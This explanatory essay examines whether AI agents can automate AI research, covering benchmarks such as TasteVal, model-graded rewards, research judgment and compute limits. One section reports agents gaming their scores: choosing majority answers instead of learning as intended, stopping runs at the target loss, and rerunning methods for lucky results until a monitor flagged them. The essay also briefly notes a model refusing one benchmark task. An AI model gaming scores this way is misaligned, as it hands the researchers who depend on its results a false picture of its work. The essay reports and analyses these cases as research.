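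Greenblatt estimates that agents' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had previously expected it to be four times longer. The estimate is based on his own judgment of a handful of projects, and others cannot repeat the comparison because he keeps the exact tasks secret.

Training on checkable tasks may not be the main cause either. Large software projects, such as the translation of Bun, are also easy to divide among many workers who know little about the whole. If ease of division matters more than the training, agents would do badly on checkable tasks that are hard to divide and fairly well on divisible tasks that can't be checked automatically. Testing agents on both kinds of task would help separate the two explanations.

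According to Greenblatt, only a small part of the current research at AI companies is easy to check and requires no new ideas. This part includes writing fast versions of precisely specified experiments, building internal tools, and testing prompts or scaffolds against a good benchmark. He therefore expects AI skill at these tasks to produce a moderate speedup, after which companies would soon run into another limit. But an agent that was vastly better than people at small, cheap experiments might find a way to make rapid progress with those alone.

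### Does the skill spread?

If training on checkable tasks also improved work that has no clear score, the gap would matter less. Two developments at Anthropic are consistent with this. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The quality of its code also rose. In August 2025, METR (2025) had found that agents often wrote working code that people could not use as is, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was of low general quality. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by mid-2026.

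Neither case shows that the skill spread by itself. A Claude model judged the success rates, and the tasks people gave Claude changed over time. Anthropic may also have trained its models directly on code quality, or improved them through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

Experienced users report that softer skills lag behind. Karpathy says "anything that feels softer is, like, worse", and doesn't expect the gains in coding to carry over smoothly. Greenblatt thinks judgment improves considerably more slowly than agents' general abilities. He suspects it transfers poorly from one field to another and depends mostly on pretraining, which he guesses advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the same model, only one on checkable tasks, and have experts grade their research decisions without knowing which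 model made them.

### Letting a model do the grading

Companies can also create a score where no simple check exists. People write a rubric, a list of criteria that good work should meet, and another model grades each attempt against it. The training formula works the same way with these grades. If four research plans score 4, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.

A rubric can cover things that tests miss, such as whether an experiment includes a fair comparison, but its value depends on the grader. The automatic paper reviewer from the previous section could hardly tell good papers from bad ones. A model trained on its scores might learn to write papers that look better without improving the weak experiments they report. Grades based on the code and logs would be more useful for training, but they take longer and cost more.

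Chen and colleagues' experiments show both the promise and the limits of model-graded scores, although their agents used the scores to choose between methods, not as rewards for their own training. The main grader was Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in a conversation and another rates the result against a rubric. Claude Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. Some of the 65% may reflect skill at satisfying the grader, because the agent was optimising the same kind of score that measured its success.

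Chen and colleagues also graded novelty, letting two agents proceed only with methods that a language model rated as sufficiently new. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, well above the ratings of the human proposals. In the Petri conversations, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. So grading for novelty can move agents away from their usual ideas, but a higher novelty rating does not guarantee a better idea.

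### The price of an honest score

Agents look for shortcuts to a high score, whatever the score measures. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right. It had the strong model choose that answer instead of learning from the weak teacher as intended. In METR's speedrun test, an agent stopped training as soon as the loss touched the target, even though the loss might not reach it in the next run. A model rewarded for such tricks during training will learn to use them more often.

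In the August study, a monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. The most common form, found in 26 of the 39 cases, was an agent rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier result. If chance variation follows a bell curve, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will on average score 1.9 standard deviations above its true value.

Prime Intellect had seen agents exploit luck in earlier speedruns, so in August it required eight runs with fixed random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. A monitor then found no cheating in hundreds of reports. But under this rule, each confirmed score takes eight times as much computation. Eight runs of a five-minute experiment on one GPU take 40 minutes, while eight runs of a three-day experiment take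 24 days.

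## Can models acquire research judgment?

When every reliable score takes days of computing, a researcher who can predict which experiments are worth running saves a lot of time. People call this skill judgment, but they also use the word for two other things.

In the invented project on document order, the researcher has to predict whether it would be more useful to repeat the experiment at a larger size or try a different ordering, and running the experiment shows whether the prediction was right. It may take years to learn whether document order is an important enough problem to justify a month of work. The choice between using the company's chips for faster learning and using them for safer models depends on what the company wants and who will be responsible for the outcome.

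An agent with perfect foresight would choose the right experiment and problem. It could also predict the outcome of each budget the company might choose, but its predictions would not determine which outcome the company should prefer. So only decisions about aims and responsibility could be impossible in principle for models, however skilled they become.

### Separating the researcher from the coder

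TasteVal, which Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe published in October 2026, measures skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In an ordinary test, a model with good ideas and buggy code would look like one with bad ideas, so TasteVal divides the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, decides what to try and what the results mean. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder may not suggest experiments or draw conclusions. Other models check the messages in both directions.

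The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning, and making models resist hostile prompts. Sherburn keeps them secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but describes one task that the test does not use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. German has 1.21 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, but all nine languages count equally when a small model trained on the selection is scored. The Researcher has to decide which web pages to throw out, how often to repeat the Zulu text, and how to order the training text.

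Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, not counting time spent thinking, and at most 120 hours overall. Sherburn tested 20 models, usually with six attempts per task, and recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts tried each task. The best human attempt is the baseline, which is a demanding standard because a model's result is the average of all its attempts.

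The division of labour does not seem to distort the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, it performed about as well as when it directed the Coder.

### How the compute multiplier works

The compute multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

M = C_expert / C_model

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. It counts the full 40 hours for the weaker attempt and only the hours until the stronger attempt first reached that score.

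Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model had instead ended at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. Sherburn averages the multipliers across attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 and a 0.25 average to 1.

This comparison is a poor measure of models far above or below the experts. For example, once a model beats the best human score, scoring even higher doesn't improve its result. Sherburn therefore compares each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) is closest in release date, then converts the result to a multiplier relative to the experts. If a new model needed half the compute of the Opus 5.0 reference, and that reference were 1.5 times as efficient as the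 experts, the new model's multiplier would be 2 × 1.5 = 3.

The table gives some of the results. In the last column, a weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
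| Best human expert | 1 | – | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven hardly changes its result. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can differ tenfold or more between tasks. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average and a human attempt cost $9,123, so the model might have done even better with a human's budget.

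The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final scores, however, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and a test found no statistically significant change in the trend.

The two measures can diverge because scores rise more and more slowly during an attempt. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score. A model that stays 0.1 ahead of the expert then reaches any given score in half the time, so a final result only 10% better gives a multiplier of 2. On such a curve, if a model's score rises by the same amount every month, its multiplier grows exponentially. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 therefore describes saved computing time, and its finished work was only 14% better than the experts'.

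### Noise, novelty and hidden scores

The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the transcripts Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through. The agents had similar trouble with weak evidence in the whole-project tests, in which experts rejected their papers.

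None of the models invented anything. Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions adjust a known recipe, "composed" ones combine known parts, "modified" ones change the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contain a part that does not exist in the literature. None of the submissions were classed as invented, nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts.

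The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either: 72% were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. The lack of inventions is therefore better evidence about the tasks than about a gap between models and people. With 40 hours on one chip, combining known methods well is probably the best strategy. Still, the fast trend comes from skill at adjusting and combining methods, and nobody knows whether it would continue on problems that need a new idea.

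Real research problems also rarely come with a ready-made score. Sherburn wrote versions of four of the tasks that withheld the validation data and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the much older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often found public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

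With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The two models kept 49% and 40% of their normal multipliers, which is no evidence that progress is slower when the score is hidden. If the penalty is constant and the multiplier doubles every 3.0 months, losing half of it sets a model back by only three months. The experts never tried the harder versions, and they might have lost as much.

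### One chip and a ten-minute score

All of these results come from experiments that fit on a single H100 and take under ten minutes to score, with little noise. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, with an average of roughly 1.7 hours of computing each. A wrong guess took an hour or two to test, and the model could use the result to make a better one.

A team planning a training run that takes months gets one attempt, so it has to judge from small experiments whether an improvement will hold in a much larger model. TasteVal does not test this judgment. A model could be excellent at finding what works on one chip but poor at recognising which of those gains will disappear at scale. A model that scores well on TasteVal would still be useful to such a team, since most of the team's early experiments are small.

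The multiplier also measures compute for a researcher who runs one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. It does not mean that a company could get the same results from half its chips, because companies run many experiments at once, and the results of one can't inform the others until it finishes. Sherburn expects the multiplier for parallel work to grow faster than the one in TasteVal, but has not measured it.

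### Guessing the result before the run

An agent that could predict every result would not need to run experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate how 269 changes would affect scores on eight competition tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects.

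If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks highest will on average improve on an average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea would. For Opus 5.5, that is 70% as much. This figure may be too high for real research, because in half of the cases Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse. Researchers usually choose among ideas that are all supposed to help, and those are probably harder to tell apart.

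In a similar test in TasteVal, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier results from the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that chance allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, which is far slower than a doubling every three months. However, a researcher may not need precise forecasts, because picking the best of several options only requires ranking them correctly.

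*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on that principle. The agent writes 15 versions of its next program, and a model compares them in pairs and picks one to run, because language models had proved unreliable at forecasting exact scores. The agent reached its usual 24-hour score in about 15 hours, a speedup of 1.6. Its average final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 if the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Running all 15 versions every time and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so better choices could add little more, and gains beyond that would require the agent to produce better ideas.

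Judgment also helps after a run has started, since a researcher can stop one that looks likely to fail. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed models the settings, the code and the first 20% of a training run, and asked them to predict the rest. The best models were slightly better than a program that only extends the curve when predicting smooth loss curves, and much better when predicting the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning. But no method could reliably identify the runs that would eventually fail.

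### Does taste go stale?

Taste comes largely from watching experiments. A researcher who has seen a hundred training runs fail recognises the signs, but this knowledge loses value as people forget and as the field moves on to methods nobody has much experience with. If that is right, taste depends on computing power. A simple way to write the argument is

change in T per month = aE − dT

where T is the team's taste, E is the number of experiments it sees each month, a is how much it learns from each one, and d is the share of its taste that goes stale each month. Taste then settles at aE/d. A team that loses half its computing power runs half as many experiments, and eventually has half the taste for choosing them. If useful results depend on E × T, its output falls to a quarter. This probably overstates the loss, because the hundredth similar experiment teaches less than the first. But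 it explains why a very clever agent with few chips might not stay ahead for long.

Thinking harder is a weak substitute for research judgment if it only means generating more ideas and choosing the best. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, even when the agent ranks them perfectly. An agent can do better by developing earlier ideas instead of drawing new ones at random. In TasteVal, making Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments raised its compute multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%, although the confidence interval for that factor (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

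Records of past experiments seem to help more. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, using about 172,000 GPU-hours. Models used these records to rank changes they had not seen before, and Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between each ranking and the real one, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

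| Comparison | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the same setting (average of five settings) | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Records only from other settings (average of five settings) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Weakest of 13 models, on one setting | −0.36 or higher | 0.64 |
| Strongest of 13 models, on the same setting | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Every result with records was better than the best result without them. In the same setting, raising a model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

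Records from other settings helped less, and they can mislead. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, had improved results in several settings. A simple statistical method based on similar past experiments therefore predicted that a variant of Muon would help in a setting called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. A language model without any records predicted the loss almost exactly, because it could take into account that Muon was already in use.

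The clearest evidence that research taste becomes outdated comes from an attempt to train it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, 2026) wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach a model to propose better experiments. In their example, a training programme with 100 updates, 32 starting points per update and 8 proposals per starting point needs 25,600 scores. Getting each score from a real experiment, at 45 GPU-hours each, would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. They instead had another language model predict most of the scores, using records of real experiments.

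With a fixed set of 100 records, the predictor at first ordered 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. This fell to 37%, worse than guessing, as training changed what the model proposed. The model had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated, such as a change to Nanochat's optimiser that the predictor rated highly but that did harm in practice. With the fixed records, proposals for Nanochat grew from 30% to 79% of the total. When Lin and colleagues regularly ran some of the most highly rated proposals and added the real results to the records, the predictor still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at the end.

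This supports the argument that judgment needs a steady supply of fresh experiments, though the supply can be small. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with only 200 real runs, and its proposals then brought larger average gains than those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. On ordinary language models, the advantage came mostly from a few large successes, since the trained model won only 57% of direct comparisons and 39% of its proposals made things worse.

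A model can also learn from far more experiments than any person sees. Zhao and colleagues found that adding related runs to the prompt cut the error in predicting loss curves by 39%, and that a small model trained on public logs predicted those curves as well as the best large model. A company that keeps detailed records of every run could let each new model learn from all of them. Computing power would still limit how quickly models learn about new methods, especially at the largest model sizes, where few runs exist. The models in Wang and colleagues' pretraining settings had at most 190 million parameters.

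### Choosing the problem

In all of these tests, someone else chose the goal. Many people doubt that models can learn to choose goals themselves, because feedback on a research direction comes too late and too rarely to train on.

The scientific record offers a partial substitute. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, to pick the more cited paper from titles and abstracts alone. Training raised one model's accuracy from 70% to 83%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 82%. The trained model also reached 83% on papers from 2025, although its training data ended in 2024. They then used its judgments as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did something similar and called citations a "noisy but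 scalable proxy".

Citations are real and plentiful feedback on problem choice, but they measure attention, which also goes to fashionable topics and famous groups. Abstracts describe finished work, so the judge often knows whether the idea succeeded, which is what someone choosing a problem most needs to find out. Most failed projects are missing from the data, as is much of the work inside AI companies. In both studies, language models also assessed the new ideas, which nobody carried out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes an earlier study in which experts rated model-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage vanished once researchers carried out the ideas.

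Kanke's study gives agents more freedom than TasteVal. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments inspired by them. Other agents then ran every experiment. Model judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. About 5% opened a new direction.

The agents were not clearly able to pick out their own best ideas. Their first choice was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. Choosing whichever experiment the agent had written down first would have worked about as well. Since the judges were also models and no human researchers took part, the study doesn't show whether people would do better. Kanke suggests testing this by giving agents and people the same budget to spend on their own ideas.

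One reason to expect models to learn problem choice is that human researchers learn it with very little feedback. A scientist may choose only a dozen directions in a career, and learns mostly from colleagues and from the history of the field. Models have read far more of that history than a scientist has. The speed of progress on TasteVal is another reason, particularly if, as Sherburn suggests, AI companies have not yet trained for this skill directly. Ryan Greenblatt's impression is that judgment improves more slowly than other abilities. The recent trend in choosing experiments does not fit that impression, though it may still be right about choosing problems.

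The sceptics are right that nobody has shown comparable progress there. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. By Kanke's account, the models matched experts' preferences little better than chance. Models can clearly learn to predict what a research community will value. Citation data can hardly show whether they can also find an important problem that the community has overlooked, because an overlooked problem has no citations.

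### Deciding what to want

Some choices would remain even if models became excellent at both. A company with a fixed number of chips has to weigh a better product next spring against research that may matter in five years, or against safety work that brings in no money. A model could learn to predict what the directors would decide, but that would not make the decision correct, because it depends on the directors' aims, which machine learning experiments cannot settle. If the decision turns out badly, shareholders, courts or the public will want to hold a person or a company responsible.

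So far, AI companies seem to have kept decisions about research priorities and budgets for people. Kanke cites METR's assessment of four leading AI developers in early 2026, which found no sign that any of them left these decisions to agents. That may reflect how good the models were at the time, and a board could also choose to hand such decisions to an agent. If people keep them, the delay may be small, since an organisation sets its aims far less often than it chooses its next experiment.

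## Will computing power and experiment time remain a limit?

An agent that always chose the right experiment would still have to run it. Its progress would then depend on two limits that people often group together as "compute". One is the total amount of computing a team can do, which grows with the number of chips it has. The other is how long a single run takes, which matters whenever the next experiment depends on the result of the last.

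### Ten rounds of three days

Suppose the project on document order needs ten rounds of experiments, each run takes three days, and nobody can design a round before seeing the results of the previous one.

| Runs side by side | Planning before each round | Experiments in total | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | None | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | None | 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | None | 10,000 | 30 |

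An agent that plans instantly cuts the project from 50 days to 30, a speedup of 1.67. More GPUs then let the team test more variants in each round, but the ten rounds still take 30 days because each experiment depends on earlier ones. If the ten experiments were independent, the team could run them all at once and finish in three days.

A team can also spread one run over several GPUs, as the NanoGPT contestants do with eight. The GPUs must keep exchanging results, so each extra one helps less, and eventually adding more no longer shortens the run. The three days in the example are for a run that has reached that point.

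The wait slows a single line of work more than it slows a whole company. With enough chips, a company could run 100 such projects at once and get 100 results every 30 days, though the projects could not build on one another's results in the meantime.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic and expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027. Companies have partly chosen this wait, using longer runs to get more training out of their chips. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018.

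### Five ways to wait less

The most common way to save time is to experiment on a smaller model. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text, so a model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth of the text, needs a hundredth of the compute. On the same hardware, a three-day run would take 43 minutes, and all ten rounds would take about seven hours.

A result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but that small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that pretraining methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over three years, that is a 16-fold gain for large models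 and a 3.4-fold gain for small ones, so a team that tested only small models would have missed much of the improvement. The difference may partly arise because researchers expected to train ever larger models and so looked for methods that suit them.

Stopping bad runs early saves computing but not necessarily time. If a team stops half of its runs after 20% of their length, the average run uses 60% as much computing as a full run, and the same chips can test 1.67 times as many ideas. But each round still lasts until its best run finishes. To save time, the team would have to act on unfinished results. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, no method could reliably identify the runs that would fail.

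A team with spare chips can also start the next round of experiments before the current one ends, by running a follow-up for each possible result. The number of runs depends on how many rounds the team starts together and how many results each experiment could have.

| Rounds started together | Days for ten rounds | Runs with two possible results | Runs with four possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
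| 1 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 5 | 6 | 62 | 682 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,023 | 349,525 |

Looking one round ahead is fairly cheap, but the cost soon explodes. The method also fails when a result is one that nobody foresaw.

Branching needs fewer runs if the agent predicts each result and starts only the follow-up that fits the prediction, while the real run checks it. At the 82% accuracy that Claude Opus 5.5 reached in the study by Bansal and colleagues, and with two possible results per experiment, starting the rounds in pairs would finish the project in 17.7 days on average, with 10.9 runs instead of 10. Replacing the runs with predictions would be much riskier, because the chance of ten correct predictions in a row is 14%. Predictions are also likely to be worst for new methods, which few people have tried.

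More efficient code shortens the run itself, so it saves both computing and time. If the code runs twice as fast, the ten rounds take 15 days. Agents are already good at this work, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol, on its own, made several efficiency improvements to the systems that run OpenAI's models. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

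Methods that need fewer calculations have more room to improve. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Companies used such savings to train bigger models rather than to shorten their largest runs.

### Eight GPUs that never wait for each other

An agent that waits for each experiment to finish before starting the next wastes much of the time available. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026) estimates that such an agent can test only about 1 to 20 solutions a day on tasks that need a lot of computing. The system described in the paper, built at Meta, runs experiments asynchronously, meaning that no experiment has to wait for the others to finish.

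A central program keeps a list of all the solutions so far, ranked by score. Eight agents each have their own GPU. As soon as an agent is free, even if the other seven are still busy, the program gives it an earlier solution to improve, usually one of the best, or sometimes two to combine. The agent writes, debugs and submits the new version, and the program scores it on data whose answers the agent can't see.

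Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 competitions from Kaggle, a site for data science contests. Each score below is roughly the percentage of human entrants the system beat, with a standard error between 3 and 4 points.

| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
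| 8 GPUs, no shared results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, newer model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Eight GPUs did about as well in three hours as one GPU did in 24, using the same total computing, so most of the work on these tasks could be done in parallel. But going from four GPUs to eight made hardly any difference after the first day. Extra GPUs helped in the long run only if later experiments could build on the results of earlier ones. When the agents started from scratch each time, eight GPUs ended up barely ahead of one.

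The last row is the most relevant to whether better agents can make up for scarce computing. The system took 24 hours to reach its score with Gemini 3.0 Pro, but only three hours to reach the same score with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is about an eighth of the GPU time, although the newer model's training data may also have included more about these public competitions. Kaggle tasks are also much smaller than experiments on frontier models.

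### How well can thinking replace computing?

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is the research labour of people and AI, and γ sets the weight of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

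If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. A team with a fixed number of chips can keep increasing its research effort by adding labour, because extra thinking makes up for missing experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements. More labour helps at first, but it can't raise research effort above a limit set by the number of chips. If σ is 0, extra labour adds nothing unless compute grows with it.

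The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming both start with equal weight (γ = 0.5).

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.893 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 16 | 325 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the labour gives nearly the same result at every elasticity from 0.5 to 2.58, so the modest speedups that companies have seen so far are weak evidence about what a thousandfold increase in AI labour would do. An elasticity slightly below 1 also limits progress less than it might seem to, because the ceiling it implies is so high.

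### One data set, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 on headcount, wages, compute and the price of renting GPUs. They reasoned that if wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will shift strongly towards compute.

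In their basic version, K is the amount of computing. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. This suggests computing and employees are good substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

Their second version counts how many experiments close to the size of a frontier model a company can afford. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but a frontier run needs 100 times as much of it, the run costs 10 times as much. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do when they have no substitute, and the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. An elasticity below zero is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable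 from zero.

The price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose, so whether computing power remains a limit depends on which one researchers need. The data can't show which.

The basic estimate is also less stable than the contrast suggests. It falls to 1.49 with only the data since 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across all checks, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements. The frontier estimate stays well below 1 in every check, although it depends on weaker data.

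Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) mentions that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its calculations.

### Are the chips already busy?

People who expect compute to hold research back argue that companies already use all the chips they can get. If every GPU is constantly running experiments, adding more agents only lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run.

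Researchers already have to compete for computing power, even at large AI companies. In the summer of 2025, the Google researcher Andrew Dai noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from photos who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough computing power at Google to work on the problem, and left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, but he left for OpenAI shortly after telling one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power, as the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports. OpenAI has warned that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast it can run experiments, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

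The opposing argument is that labour can make better use of the available computing power. Even if every chip is busy, many may be running badly chosen experiments. Chips also sit idle for some of the time companies pay for. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that research tends to use GPUs less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. An agent that notices a crash at night and restarts the job gets more experiments out of the same chips.

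Such savings multiply, so if agents combined Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold saving on TasteVal with code that runs twice as fast, and stopped half of the runs early, they would need about 7.7 times less compute. The real figure would probably be lower, because TasteVal partly measures skill at knowing which runs to stop, so its 2.3-fold saving already includes some of the benefit of stopping runs early.

A 7.7-fold saving would be very valuable, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold or thousandfold growth in AI labour that some forecasts assume. People already test ideas on small models and stop hopeless runs, so agents would have to find savings beyond those. METR saw no sign that experiment compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but that finding covers only one company and one year.

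Much of the dispute is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If they do, savings in computing power will have to keep growing to offset the increase. But if researchers learn to extrapolate better from small models, each generation of chips will let them run many more useful experiments.

Companies could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, or using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. Asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. But by the calculation above, their answers about doubling would barely help to tell an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 2.58. An experiment that gave some teams 100 times as much AI labour would be more informative.

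### Where the compute goes

Final training runs account for little of the compute that companies use for research and development. Denain and Wu compared three companies, using stock market filings for the two Chinese ones.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
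| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, but also for producing artificial training data and for training models that the companies never released. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain, and would be about 12% without the company's video models.

These figures conflict with an assumption behind the earlier estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI, that every company always spends one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute. In Denain and Wu's data, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research and development for each dollar on final runs, though the reports may define training differently. An incorrect ratio would not affect either estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make the frontier estimate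 badly wrong.

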